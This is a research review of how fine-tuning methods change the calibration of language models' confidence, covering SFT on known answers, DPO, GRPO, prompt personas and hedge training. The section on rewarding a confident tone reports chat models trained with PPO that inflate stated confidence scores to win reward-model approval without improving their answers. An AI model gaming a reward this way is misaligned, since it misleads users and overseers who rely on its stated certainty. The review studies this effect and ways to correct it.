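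A Mistral-7B chat model was trained for ten passes over the data, once with standard direct preference optimization (DPO) and once with a bounded version. After one pass the results were almost the same, with 1,630 confident errors under standard DPO and 1,591 under the bounded version. After eight passes, the count under standard DPO had risen to 2,409 and accuracy had fallen from 47.6% to 43.8%. The bounded version had 1,559 confident errors at that point, 35% fewer, and its accuracy was still 47.6%.

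That is decent evidence that growing margins contribute to confident errors in long training runs, but weaker evidence about ordinary runs, since the benefit after a single pass was only 2.4%. Calibration still worsened with the bound, with ECE rising from 0.279 to 0.363 over the ten passes, compared with 0.282 to 0.410 under standard DPO. On Qwen3-8B, standard DPO didn't produce runaway margins, and the bound made little difference.

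### Earlier studies that disagree

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) blamed instruction tuning rather than RLHF for harming calibration. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on instructions and then applied RLHF, measuring the ECE of single-token predictions in ordinary text, in statements of fact and on MMLU. The harm generally grew with each pass over the instruction data, while three passes of RLHF added no significant further harm.

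This doesn't necessarily contradict the results on DPO. Zhu and colleagues started RLHF from a model that instruction tuning had already damaged, and they trained only a small LoRA correction. In their instruction-tuning experiments, LoRA did much less harm than training all the weights, with ECE often changing by only about 0.001 from one pass to the next. Their RLHF run may therefore have changed the model too little to show an effect. Nobody seems to have tested this by repeating the run with full training.

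Zhu and colleagues also found that the training data mattered. Alpaca, a set of instructions and replies that a GPT model generated from 175 seed tasks, harmed calibration more than OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. On MMLU, one pass over the OpenAssistant data improved calibration compared with the base model, perhaps because the model had learned to follow the question format, but further passes made calibration worse. They attribute the difference between the datasets to the greater variety of the human replies. They acknowledge that this explanation rests mostly on intuition, although a plot of the replies by meaning showed Alpaca's in tighter clusters.

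Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, questioned whether tuning has a general effect on calibration. They compared base and tuned versions of models from six families on five benchmarks, using two error metrics and three ways of reading confidence. ECE fell after tuning in some cases, including OLMo-7B on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, and Llama-3-8B on the humanities questions in MMLU. Those improvements disappeared under static calibration error, which covers the confidence in every option. Some came back when they read confidence from the least likely token in each option, but none was larger than about 6%.

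When Oh and Hwang measured static calibration error using the probability of the answer letter, calibration got worse for every model on every benchmark. They call this the stricter analysis for two reasons that don't depend on the outcome. Using letters avoids the problem of options that share most of their words, and a good metric should account for misplaced confidence in the options a model rejects. Some models appeared to improve under other combinations of metric and probability measure, so the paper's conclusion depends on accepting those reasons. A perhaps more useful finding is that the models' ranking by damage was nearly the same on every benchmark, with OLMo-7B worst and Qwen2-72B least affected. This suggests that each developer's training recipe matters more than the choice of test.

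### What carries over to narrow fine-tuning

A study of narrow fine-tuning therefore has to compare the result with the chat model it started from. On MMLU, the base version of Gemma 3 (4B) had an ECE of 0.06, and the ordinary chat version had an ECE of 0.42. If someone trained the chat version to sound cheerful and then measured an ECE of 0.43, comparing that only with the base model would make the cheerfulness training seem responsible for the whole increase, when nearly all of it was there before that training began.

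That model's ECE is about equal to its error rate, which means it puts nearly all its probability on its chosen letter for almost every question. Further training can't raise this confidence much, so a cheerful version's ECE could get noticeably worse only if it made more mistakes. Llama 3.1 (8B) has an ECE of 0.17 and an error rate of 31%, so its confidence could still rise. This difference alone could make the same narrow training look harmless on one model and harmful on the other.

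None of these experiments isolates tone, persona or refusal. Chat training changes a model's style, its knowledge of question formats and its training objective together, and even the Tülu 3 sequence changes both the data and the objective at each stage. The results still suggest what to expect from narrow training, but some of the expectations conflict. A set of warm replies is probably less varied than Alpaca, which should make the harm to calibration worse. But such sets are often small, and developers often train on them with LoRA, both of which should limit the harm. Preference training looks riskier than SFT, especially over many passes through the data.

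An experiment could separate these effects by fine-tuning two copies of the same chat model with the same method and number of replies, one on replies in the target tone and the other on replies in a neutral tone. If both copies lose the same amount of calibration on identical prompts, the loss comes from further training in general, not from the tone.

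## Fine-tuning on answers the model already knows

Training a model for tone or persona usually teaches it few new facts. Most examples restate something the model could already have said, in a warmer, firmer or more playful voice. No study seems to have directly tested whether this kind of repetition makes a model overconfident, and the closest evidence comes from training on exam questions. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* that training on questions a model could already answer left it more overconfident than training on questions it got wrong. Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict with this result, because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on exam questions made their models better calibrated.

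### Known and unknown questions

Wang and colleagues used the chat version of Llama 3 (8B) and OpenBookQA, a set of four-option school science questions. To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each training question many times, with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. A question counted as known if the model's most probable answer was right every time. It counted as unknown if the model never got it right, even when they sampled its answers with some randomness. They left out the questions in between. A model guessing among four options would sometimes be right, so "unknown" mostly means that the model tended to choose a wrong answer.

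They then built six training sets of equal size, with ratios of unknown to known questions from 5:0 to 0:5, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. They tested the copies on new OpenBookQA questions and on two other exams, ARC-Challenge (harder school science) and MathQA. On all three, expected calibration error (ECE) rose as the share of known questions grew, and even the step from 5:0 to 4:1 raised it. Accuracy followed no regular trend, so it can't explain the rise in ECE. Wang and colleagues plot the ECEs without printing the values, so the size of the effect is hard to state exactly. The direction was the same for Llama 2 (13B), Qwen2.5 (7B) and Mistral (7B), for medical questions with free-text answers, and when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA correction.

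The course of training is more informative than the final ECE. When the model was trained only on known questions, its accuracy on the OpenBookQA test levelled off after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept climbing. By the end, its average confidence was above 85% for its right answers and for its wrong ones. When it was trained only on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. At step 600 the AUROC was 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions and 0.77 for the one trained on known questions, so the latter's confidence was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

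### How the loss keeps falling

The SFT loss on an answer is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives it. Suppose the right answer to a known question starts at p = 0.90, for a loss of 0.105. It is already the model's first choice, so accuracy on this question can't improve. Training can still lower the loss, to 0.010 at p = 0.99 and 0.001 at p = 0.999, but only by making the model more confident in that answer. If the right answer to an unknown question starts at p = 0.10, the loss is 2.303. Raising p to 0.60 cuts the loss to 0.511 and turns a wrong answer into a right one.

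Each training step pushes up the right answer's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer, so sharpening slows as p grows but never stops. Guo and colleagues described the same process in image classifiers that had learned nearly all of their training examples. A chat model can start fine-tuning in that position because it learned many of the answers in pretraining. It is less certain that the sharpening extends to new questions, but presumably the weight changes that widen the gaps between logits on mastered questions also widen them on similar questions, including those the model gets wrong.

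### CogCalib

The obvious remedy is to delete the known questions, but this didn't work reliably. Removing a quarter of them improved calibration on ARC-Challenge and worsened it on OpenBookQA. Wang and colleagues therefore kept all the data and changed the loss, in a method they call CogCalib:

L = −ln p + I × α × L(cal),

where L(cal) is a penalty on overconfidence, α sets its strength, and I is 1 for known questions and 0 for unknown ones. Asking every question dozens of times during training would be too slow, so CogCalib treats a question as known when −ln p is below a threshold. As the model learns, CogCalib refits the threshold on a separate set of questions. The penalty can be label smoothing, a version of it that acts only on logit gaps above a set margin, or a term that rewards spreading probability more evenly.

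The table shows results for Llama 3 (8B) after training on OpenBookQA. ARC-Easy is the easier half of the ARC science exam, and the last two rows are subjects from MMLU.

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary SFT | ECE, ordinary SFT | ECE, CogCalib with label smoothing | ECE, CogCalib with margin | ECE, CogCalib with even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84.8% | 0.112 | 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.073 |
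| ARC-Challenge | 79.1% | 0.180 | 0.075 | 0.058 | 0.028 |
| ARC-Easy | 84.1% | 0.135 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.049 |
| History | 77.6% | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.098 | 0.063 |
| Psychology | 73.5% | 0.234 | 0.148 | 0.144 | 0.095 |

If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. After ordinary SFT, that sum is between 96% and 98% in every row, although accuracy varies by 11 points, so the model's average confidence was about the same on easy and hard exams. CogCalib reduced ECE in every case, and on OpenBookQA accuracy rose slightly, to between 85.6% and 86.2%. Across the experiments with this model, CogCalib reduced ECE by an average of 57%.

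Accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues applied the penalty to all questions, or to a random selection of the same size as the targeted set. This supports treating the two kinds of data differently, but it is evidence about how to preserve accuracy more than about what causes overconfidence.

### Studies in which SFT improves calibration

*Know When You're Wrong* trained the chat version of Qwen3-4B on seven tasks, including reading comprehension, news classification, trivia and school maths. One copy went through SFT, one through direct preference optimization (DPO), and one through group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The averages over the seven tasks were:

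| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT lowered confidence where it had been too high. On CommonsenseQA, the least confident tenth of answers had an average confidence of 0.79 before training, but only 41% of them were right. After SFT, the least confident tenth averaged 0.46, and 46% were right.

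GRPO and DPO both lowered the model's ECE, and DPO did so on all four classification tasks, although the paper describes both methods as degrading calibration. Most of the improvement came from higher accuracy, since confidence stayed close to 1 for most answers. However, DPO reduced AUROC. The result therefore shows that SFT corrected overconfidence that GRPO and DPO left in place, but it is weak evidence that DPO creates overconfidence.

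In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast with much less data. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 500 CommonsenseQA questions and also tested the models on OpenBookQA, which was not in the training data.

| Model and training | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA ECE | OpenBookQA accuracy | OpenBookQA ECE |
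|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, before | 67.5% | 0.299 | 78.8% | 0.190 |
| 1.7B, SFT | 68.6% | 0.074 | 79.2% | 0.046 |
| 1.7B, GRPO | 73.7% | 0.244 | 86.2% | 0.115 |
| 4B, before | 77.0% | 0.210 | 88.4% | 0.107 |
| 4B, SFT | 79.1% | 0.088 | 89.8% | 0.048 |
| 4B, GRPO | 81.8% | 0.170 | 92.8% | 0.067 |
| 8B, before | 80.5% | 0.168 | 91.6% | 0.072 |
| 8B, SFT | 81.3% | 0.060 | 91.8% | 0.043 |
| 8B, GRPO | 83.8% | 0.148 | 94.4% | 0.049 |

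Part of this contrast comes from where Yaldiz and colleagues measured confidence. The SFT models gave an answer letter straight away, while the GRPO models reasoned first. After reasoning, the letter mostly copies a conclusion the model has already written. Yaldiz and colleagues showed this by replacing the model's reasoning with reasoning that led to a different option. On CommonsenseQA, the models switched to the new option in 92% to 99% of cases and were still nearly certain of it. Even before any fine-tuning, more than 97% of the CommonsenseQA answers sampled after reasoning had a probability above 0.99, so GRPO had hardly any moderately confident answers to reinforce.

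Other results show that SFT does not always help. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on a stronger model's solutions to maths problems, keeping only those with the right final answer. They then tested how well the model's confidence before it began to reason predicted which problems it would solve. The average AUROC fell from 0.594 to 0.526, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Two of the four tests were AIME competitions with 30 problems each, so the exact figures are rather noisy, but they show no sign of improvement.

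*Confident in a Confidence Score* measured how well confidence ranked outputs by quality in 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure, covering translation, question answering and maths. SFT made the ranking worse in 112 combinations and better in 104, and the statistically significant changes were also split almost evenly, 43 against 47. Only two combinations got significantly worse between the first pass over the data and the last. But a ranking score doesn't change if confidence rises by the same amount everywhere, so these results don't rule out the sharpening that Wang and colleagues observed.

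### Why the results can differ

The 2026 studies trained models on the tested task with correct labels, including questions the models got wrong. Including them probably matters a lot, because log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those in the training data. If a model's first choice is right on 80% of a set of two-option questions, the best confidence over the full set is 0.80. If only the questions it gets right are kept, a confidence of 0.80 gives an average loss of 0.22 and 0.99 gives 0.01, so training on them encourages the overconfidence that training on the full set would correct.

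This would also explain why deleting questions the model can already answer is an unreliable remedy, since it can leave a training set with too many questions the model gets wrong, which is also unrepresentative. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the overconfidence in chat models to preference collapse, and they likewise found that fine-tuning on domain knowledge reduces this overconfidence.

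*Know When You're Wrong* trained a model on its own correct answers to maths and trivia questions, but measured its confidence on these tasks with a separate question, which asked the model whether its answer was correct. The training data for that question deliberately mixed right and wrong answers, so this training is not a clear counterexample. Yaldiz and colleagues also improved GRPO by adding information about errors. When the model answered wrongly, they trained it towards equal probabilities for all options, and the ECE of the 1.7B model on CommonsenseQA fell from 0.244 to 0.160 with no loss of accuracy.

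Correct labels don't guarantee good calibration. Wang and colleagues' ordinary SFT run used the correct labels for OpenBookQA, including for questions the model didn't know, and still ended with an ECE of 0.112. Repetition may be part of the reason, because once the model has memorized a question, it counts as known, and further passes can only make the model more confident in its answer. *Know When You're Wrong* trained for 1,600 steps of 32 examples on a set of about 35,000, or roughly one and a half passes. Yaldiz and colleagues made up to five passes but reported the checkpoint that did best on the test set, which probably makes their results look better than they should. Wang and colleagues' results tables don't include the chat model's ECE before fine-tuning, so their ordinary SFT may have improved on it too.

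### From exam questions to tone

None of these experiments tested tone datasets, so applying this to them is an inference. The argument for it is that a tone dataset gives no signal about which answers are right. Suppose a developer collects a chat model's most probable replies and rewrites them in a cheerful voice without checking the facts. Every target then matches the model's first choice, even when that choice is wrong, and the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the answer it would have given anyway. CogCalib's threshold wouldn't catch confident mistakes, because it depends only on how probable an answer is.

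The effect on calibration depends on how the developer obtained the replies. If the developer sampled them in proportion to the model's own probabilities, an answer with a probability of 0.7 would appear in about 70% of the replies to the question. With enough data, minimizing the loss would then not require changing that probability. It could require a change if the developer instead picked the most probable reply or kept only replies that a reviewer judged correct.

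The effect may also be small in tone training, because most of the loss on a chatty reply falls on words that carry the style, whereas all the loss on an exam question falls on the answer. Suppose a reply contains one fact at p = 0.9 and 30 unfamiliar style words at p = 0.2. The pull on the fact is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the combined pull on the style words is 30 × (1 − 0.2) = 24. But models pick up a new style early in training, and the facts then make up a larger share of the remaining loss. If tone training does cause sharpening, it should therefore appear late, after several passes over the data.

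A new style can also hurt calibration by lowering accuracy. In *Know When You're Wrong*, training Qwen3-4B on the original written solutions to school maths problems lowered its accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%. Training it on its own correct solutions instead raised accuracy to 94.6%. The two sets of solutions differed in their reasoning steps as well as their wording, so this is only a rough guide to what a change of tone would do.

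To confirm the inference, a researcher could run the comparison of target-tone and neutral replies twice, once on questions the model already answers correctly and once on questions it gets wrong. Every reply would give the correct answer. After each training pass, the researcher would test all four fine-tuned copies on the same neutral exam questions. If training on known answers causes the overconfidence, answer probabilities should keep rising after accuracy has levelled off in both copies trained on known questions, and rise clearly less in the other two. If they rise only in the copies trained on the target tone, the tone is responsible.

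## Rewarding a confident tone

If reward models favour responses that sound certain, preference training can give a chat model a confident tone that nobody asked for. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this early on in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, using two small open models and taking a number from 0 to 10 at the end of a response as the measure of confidence. They present strong evidence that reward models favour high numbers. Their evidence that ordinary preference training worsens calibration is weaker than they suggest, although one control run shows a severe effect.

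### Reward models prefer the higher number

Leng and colleagues started from RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. They added an instruction to each prompt to end the response with a confidence score from 0 to 10, then appended the scores themselves, choosing randomly from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. Two copies of a response could then differ only in their score, so any difference in reward had to come from the score.

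They gave these texts to ArmoRM, a reward model based on Llama 3 (8B), and to Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a chat model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). A DPO model can also serve as a reward model, with the reward based on how much training raised a response's probability. Both models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher number, whether the response was the better or the worse one in its pair. When the worse response had the high number and the better one had the low number, the models scored the worse response higher much more often than on the original pairs. The paper shows these results in charts but doesn't give the counts. Other reward models had the same bias to varying degrees, and it was weaker when the researchers included the number without the instruction explaining it.

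A reward model's lower score for a response with a confidence of 2 may be justified, since a judge who can't check an answer has some reason to trust it less when its author doubts it. Human raters might do the same. But training a chat model on these scores creates a problem, because the chat model writes the confidence number itself and can get a higher score by raising that number without improving the answer.

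### From the reward model to the chat model

For this step Leng and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes the tokens of a response more likely if its reward was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower. Suppose a model always gives the same answer, half the time with a confidence of 6 and a reward of 1.0, and half the time with a confidence of 9 and a reward of 1.4. The average reward is 1.2, so each update makes 9 more likely and 6 less likely, whether or not the answer is correct.

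Leng and colleagues first compared public models before and after preference training. On CommonsenseQA, the versions with only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gave a fairly wide range of confidence scores, while the versions with PPO or DPO mostly gave scores near the top. The researchers then ran PPO themselves on Llama 3 (8B) and Mistral (7B) with 20,480 prompts. One run used ordinary prompts, which did not ask for confidence. Another used the same reward model but added the confidence instruction to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The researchers treat this run as a control for one of their corrections, but it tests the mechanism better, since a model seldom has reason to write a confidence score in ordinary training.

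The table shows results for Llama 3 (8B) when it answered without reasoning first. Each cell gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence, with AUROC in brackets. PPO-M and PPO-C are the two corrections that Leng and colleagues propose.

| Test | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO with confidence instruction | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.861 (0.52) | 0.884 (0.50) | 0.895 (0.50) | 0.839 (0.57) | 0.803 (0.53) |
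| SciQ (science exams) | 0.093 (0.61) | 0.068 (0.65) | 0.096 (0.50) | 0.027 (0.61) | 0.032 (0.59) |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 (0.59) | 0.173 (0.58) | 0.222 (0.51) | 0.121 (0.56) | 0.046 (0.58) |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.461 (0.55) | 0.425 (0.54) | 0.548 (0.52) | 0.399 (0.58) | 0.349 (0.49) |
| Object counting | 0.505 (0.52) | 0.508 (0.50) | 0.497 (0.50) | 0.479 (0.52) | 0.441 (0.53) |
| Professional exams (MMLU) | 0.431 (0.52) | 0.408 (0.49) | 0.495 (0.50) | 0.385 (0.49) | 0.332 (0.53) |

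The paper's text describes ordinary PPO as degrading calibration, but here it lowered ECE on four of the six tests, mainly because the model became more accurate. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4%. Assuming the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence rose less, from about 92.6% to 93.7%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed. AUROC fell on five tests, by about 0.02 at most. For Mistral, ECE rose on five tests, by no more than 1.7 points.

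The confidence instruction did much more damage to Llama. The same calculation puts its average stated confidence at 99% or 100% on every test, and its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52. A model that wrote 10 after nearly every answer would produce these figures, and its stated confidence would be useless for selective answering. Llama's confidence was nearly as high when it reasoned before answering.

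In Mistral, the confidence instruction raised ECE by at most 4.4 points compared with the model before PPO. Its training used a different reward model, a fifth of the learning rate and a penalty five times as strong for drifting from the starting model. Any of these differences could explain the smaller increase, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The result suggests that a biased reward model need not ruin the calibration of stated confidence if training uses a low learning rate and a strong drift penalty.

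### Two ways to correct the reward

PPO-M retrains the reward model before PPO begins. Each training example contains a chosen response c and a rejected response r, and each of them appears once with a high confidence score h and once with a low score l. The loss is

L = −ln σ(R(c, h) − R(c, l)) − ln σ(R(r, l) − R(r, h)),

where R is the reward and σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The loss falls when the high score earns more on the chosen response and the low score earns more on the rejected one. Leng and colleagues took about 2,500 pairs from each of twelve preference datasets. Where a dataset rated its responses, they kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality.

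PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how PPO uses it. It removes the confidence line from the response, obtains the reward r̂ for the remaining text, and computes

reward = r̂ + w × (r̂ − Δ) × (s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, Δ is a running average of recent rewards and w is 2. Suppose the running average is 1.0. A response with r̂ = 1.5 earns 1.9 if it states a confidence of 0.9, but only 1.2 if it states 0.2. A response with r̂ = 0.5 earns 0.1 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.8 at a confidence of 0.2.

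Both corrections gave a lower ECE than ordinary PPO on all six tests. AUROC, which measures discrimination, was higher than with ordinary PPO on only three tests for PPO-M and four for PPO-C, and it never exceeded 0.62. Much of the improvement in ECE may come from lower confidence overall. On TruthfulQA, the ordinary PPO model strongly favoured a stated confidence of 10, and the PPO-M model favoured 9. If the PPO-M model had written 9 after every CommonsenseQA answer, its ECE would have been about 0.13, close to the 0.121 that Leng and colleagues measured.

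The design of the rewards helps explain this, since neither correction checks whether an answer is right. "Chosen" means that someone preferred the response, and a high r̂ means that the reward model scored it well, so a fluent wrong answer can still earn a bonus for high confidence. The PPO-C bonus also increases linearly with s. If a model predicts that its response will score above the average, however narrowly, it maximizes its expected bonus by stating 10, and if it predicts a score below the average, by stating 0. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a model that assigns its answer a 60% chance of being right would maximize its expected score by stating 60%. But both methods need no answer key, so they can be used on open-ended conversation.

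Neither correction reduced general ability much. On MT-Bench, which rates multi-turn conversations out of 10, Llama scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. Raising w from 0.5 to 2 lowered PPO-C's ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.155 to 0.046, but also lowered its MT-Bench score from 8.03 to 7.87.

Leng and colleagues also added the PPO-M loss to the DPO loss and used the combined loss to train a Mistral model that had already gone through DPO. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, ECE fell from 0.418 to 0.189 and AUROC rose from 0.525 to 0.718. This is the paper's best evidence that correcting the reward can improve discrimination. On CommonsenseQA without reasoning, ECE fell from 0.177 to 0.051. But ordinary DPO on the same pairs without confidence scores lowered it to 0.116, so about half of the improvement came from the extra training.

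### Stated confidence and answer probabilities

These experiments measured only stated confidence. A reward for high numbers acts on the number directly and on the answer only indirectly. If the model writes an answer a and then a confidence score s, the probability of the pair is

p(a, s) = p(a) × p(s | a).

Token-probability confidence is p(a), and stated confidence comes from p(s | a). Suppose the reward gives a bonus h(s) that depends only on the score. The formula for the optimum of reinforcement learning from human feedback, with penalty strength β, then gives

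p′(s | a) ∝ p(s | a) × exp(h(s)/β),

p′(a) ∝ p(a) × Σ p(s | a) × exp(h(s)/β),

where the sum runs over all scores. Take a model that is evenly split between answers A and B, and that states high confidence 90% of the time after A and 50% of the time after B. If the bonus triples the weight of a high score, the trained model states high confidence 96% of the time after A and 75% after B. The probability of A rises from 50% to 58%, because A is more often followed by a high score. If the model had stated high confidence equally often after both answers, their probabilities would not have changed at all.

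In theory, rewarding confident scores can greatly inflate a model's stated confidence while barely changing its answer probabilities. Real training may not reach this optimum, and because both outputs depend on the same weights, changing one can also change the other.

Later research shows that the confidence existing models state is only loosely related to the probability they assign to their answers. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight multiple-choice tasks. The models stated their confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers took the probability of the chosen option from the logits. The correlation between the two across questions averaged only 0.135, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

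The instruction-tuned models had an average ECE of 0.287 for stated confidence, compared with 0.191 for the base models. Their stated confidence was also further from their answer probabilities. The two measures were slightly more correlated in the tuned models (0.172 against 0.118), but this difference was not statistically significant. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the base models' prompts included two solved examples with confidence scores of 4 and 5 or 5 and 6, which may have lowered their stated confidence and so improved their calibration. The tuned models' prompts had no such pair of examples.

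Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel. If a model writes 9 or 10 after almost every answer, its scores can't reflect differences in how sure it is, even when its answer probabilities vary. In their regressions, a wider spread of scores went with a higher correlation between scores and answer probabilities, but also with a larger average gap between them. The idea that bunched scores lose information fits Leng and colleagues' run with the confidence instruction, where AUROC fell to about 0.5 as the scores bunched at the top.

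### Tone set by a prompt

A prompt can also change how confident a model sounds, which makes it an easy way to test whether tone affects calibration without changing the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues put short remarks before the questions. Some praised the model ("Your last answer was perfect"), some criticized it, and some were unrelated to the task ("Square circles can run faster than triangles"). They averaged the results over eight tasks and three models, which appear to be base versions.

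| Text before the question | Average stated confidence (0 to 10) | Correlation with answer probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to report the answer's probability | 8.40 | 0.22 |

Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks all raised stated confidence and weakened its link to the answer probabilities. The instruction to report the answer's probability did not significantly change either. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tone of a prompt can inflate confidence. This is true of praise, but irrelevant remarks raised confidence more than half as much as praise did, and criticism raised it slightly less than irrelevant remarks. Much of the effect may therefore come from unexpected text of any kind.

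Telling the model in the prompt how to behave has had mixed results. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) began their prompts to a June 2023 version of ChatGPT with either "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT". The two roles produced almost the same distribution of stated confidence. The confident role had an ECE of 0.274 and an AUROC of 0.568, while the cautious role had an ECE of 0.281 and an AUROC of 0.595.

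By contrast, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* that personas had a clear effect on models' confidence estimates. They tested Llama 3 (70B), Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on physics, chemistry and biology questions from high school to expert level. All three models gave higher estimates in the role of an expert and lower ones in the role of a layman, although their accuracy was about the same in both.

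One likely reason for the difference is that the studies asked different questions. Xiong and colleagues asked the model how confident it was in its own answer. Xu and colleagues had the model answer as an expert or a layman, but their confidence prompt described another person, "A", with that level of expertise and asked how many of ten questions A would get right. It is reasonable to expect an expert to get more right, but the estimates were wrong because the model did not answer any better when it played one. Xu and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence that an expert persona makes a model more confident in its own answers.

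This can't be the whole explanation, because Xu and colleagues also ran a version that addressed the model as "you" and assigned it a race, gender and age. Llama 3 and Claude 3 gave lower confidence estimates with a female persona than with a male one, though their accuracy changed little. GPT-4o's estimates hardly varied.

The timing of the question probably matters too. In the study by Xiong and colleagues, the model reasoned step by step before giving its answer and confidence together, so it could base its confidence on that reasoning. Xu and colleagues asked for the estimate separately, without an answer, so the persona was one of the few things the model could base it on. Asking separately also left more room for confidence to rise. On 100 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, GPT-4o's average stated confidence was 87% when it gave the estimate with its answer and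 25% when it gave the estimate separately. Xiong and colleagues' "confident" ChatGPT was right 71% of the time, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 98%, which left almost no room for an increase. This doesn't explain why the "cautious" prompt failed to lower its confidence.

### Confident wording with the facts unchanged

Most users never see a confidence score and judge a model by its wording. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) used 800 human-rated texts from five sources, including newspaper comments, online debates and scientific writing, to train models to score assertiveness. They compared the assertiveness of a model's explanations with its internal certainty, using political statements that fact-checkers had rated true or false. Assertiveness and certainty were only weakly related,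 and explanations tended to be too assertive when certainty was low. The automatic scores agreed well with people's own impressions of assertiveness, so readers would probably notice the confident tone without realizing that the model's certainty was low.

This suggests that assertive wording can change without a matching change in internal confidence, just as a stated confidence number can. It doesn't show how training on such wording would affect calibration. The direct test would be to fine-tune a model on answers rewritten in a more confident tone, with every fact kept the same. None of these studies did that. Leng and colleagues rewarded a stated confidence number, and the others compared existing models or changed their prompts.

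If every rewritten answer in the SFT data ends with "I'm certain of this", a model would minimize its loss on that sentence by adding it to every answer, right or wrong. If "certain" counts as 100%, the ECE of the model's stated confidence would then equal its error rate, and its AUROC would be 0.5, much like Llama's after PPO with the confidence instruction. To avoid this, the examples would have to express doubt where the model is likely to be wrong, which is the idea behind training on hedged answers.

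The probabilities of the answers might hardly change, since the added sentence comes after the answer and is the same every time. If they did rise, the cause could be that fine-tuning repeated answers the model could already give, which would also happen with a neutral tone. The effect of putting confident words before the answer, as in "It is definitely Paris", is harder to predict. The model then generates the answer after those words, so the answer's probability may differ from its probability after a neutral prompt.

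## Training a model to express doubt

A hedge such as "possibly" is informative only if the model uses it for some answers and not for others. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models on answers whose wording varied with the model's own uncertainty, and tried not to change the answers themselves. They mostly succeeded on short trivia questions. But the hedges reflect how consistently the model gives an answer, which can be quite different from how often that answer is right.

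### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

When a chat model answers the same question several times, it may give conflicting answers and sound sure of each one. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT) turns this disagreement into training data. It first samples ten answers to each question at the model's ordinary probabilities. A second model then compares each answer with the other nine, and the share that don't contradict it becomes the confidence in that answer. A table based on studies of how people interpret words of probability converts this number into one of nine hedges, ranging from "impossible" (up to 0.1) through "possible" (0.4 to 0.55) to "certain" (above 0.9).

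Finally, the hedge goes into the answer. In the "interweave" version a language model works it into the sentence, and in the "postfix" version a stock phrase such as "It is likely." follows the answer. The chat model then goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the hedged answers. Suppose the ten answers to a question about a film's director name three people:

| Director named | Answers | Share of the other nine that agree | Hedge |
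|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.56 | likely |
| B | 3 | 0.22 | unlikely |
| C | 1 | 0.00 | impossible |

All ten hedged answers go into the training set. Ignoring the hedges, the answers are still split 60%, 30% and 10%, so the SFT loss doesn't push the model to change its answers. But Eikema and colleagues also balanced the training set across confidence levels. If they did this by dropping individual answers rather than whole questions, the proportions for some questions would have shifted, so an experiment is still needed to check that the answers stay the same.

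### The faithfulness score

The faithfulness of a response is

F = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |D(a) − C(a)|,

where n is the number of claims in the response, C(a) is the confidence in claim a from the agreement between samples, and D(a) is its decisiveness, meaning how certain the wording sounds on a scale from 0 to 1. If a model states an answer flatly (D = 1) and only 40% of its samples agree, F is 0.4. GPT-5 rated the decisiveness, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the researchers' own on 100 answers.

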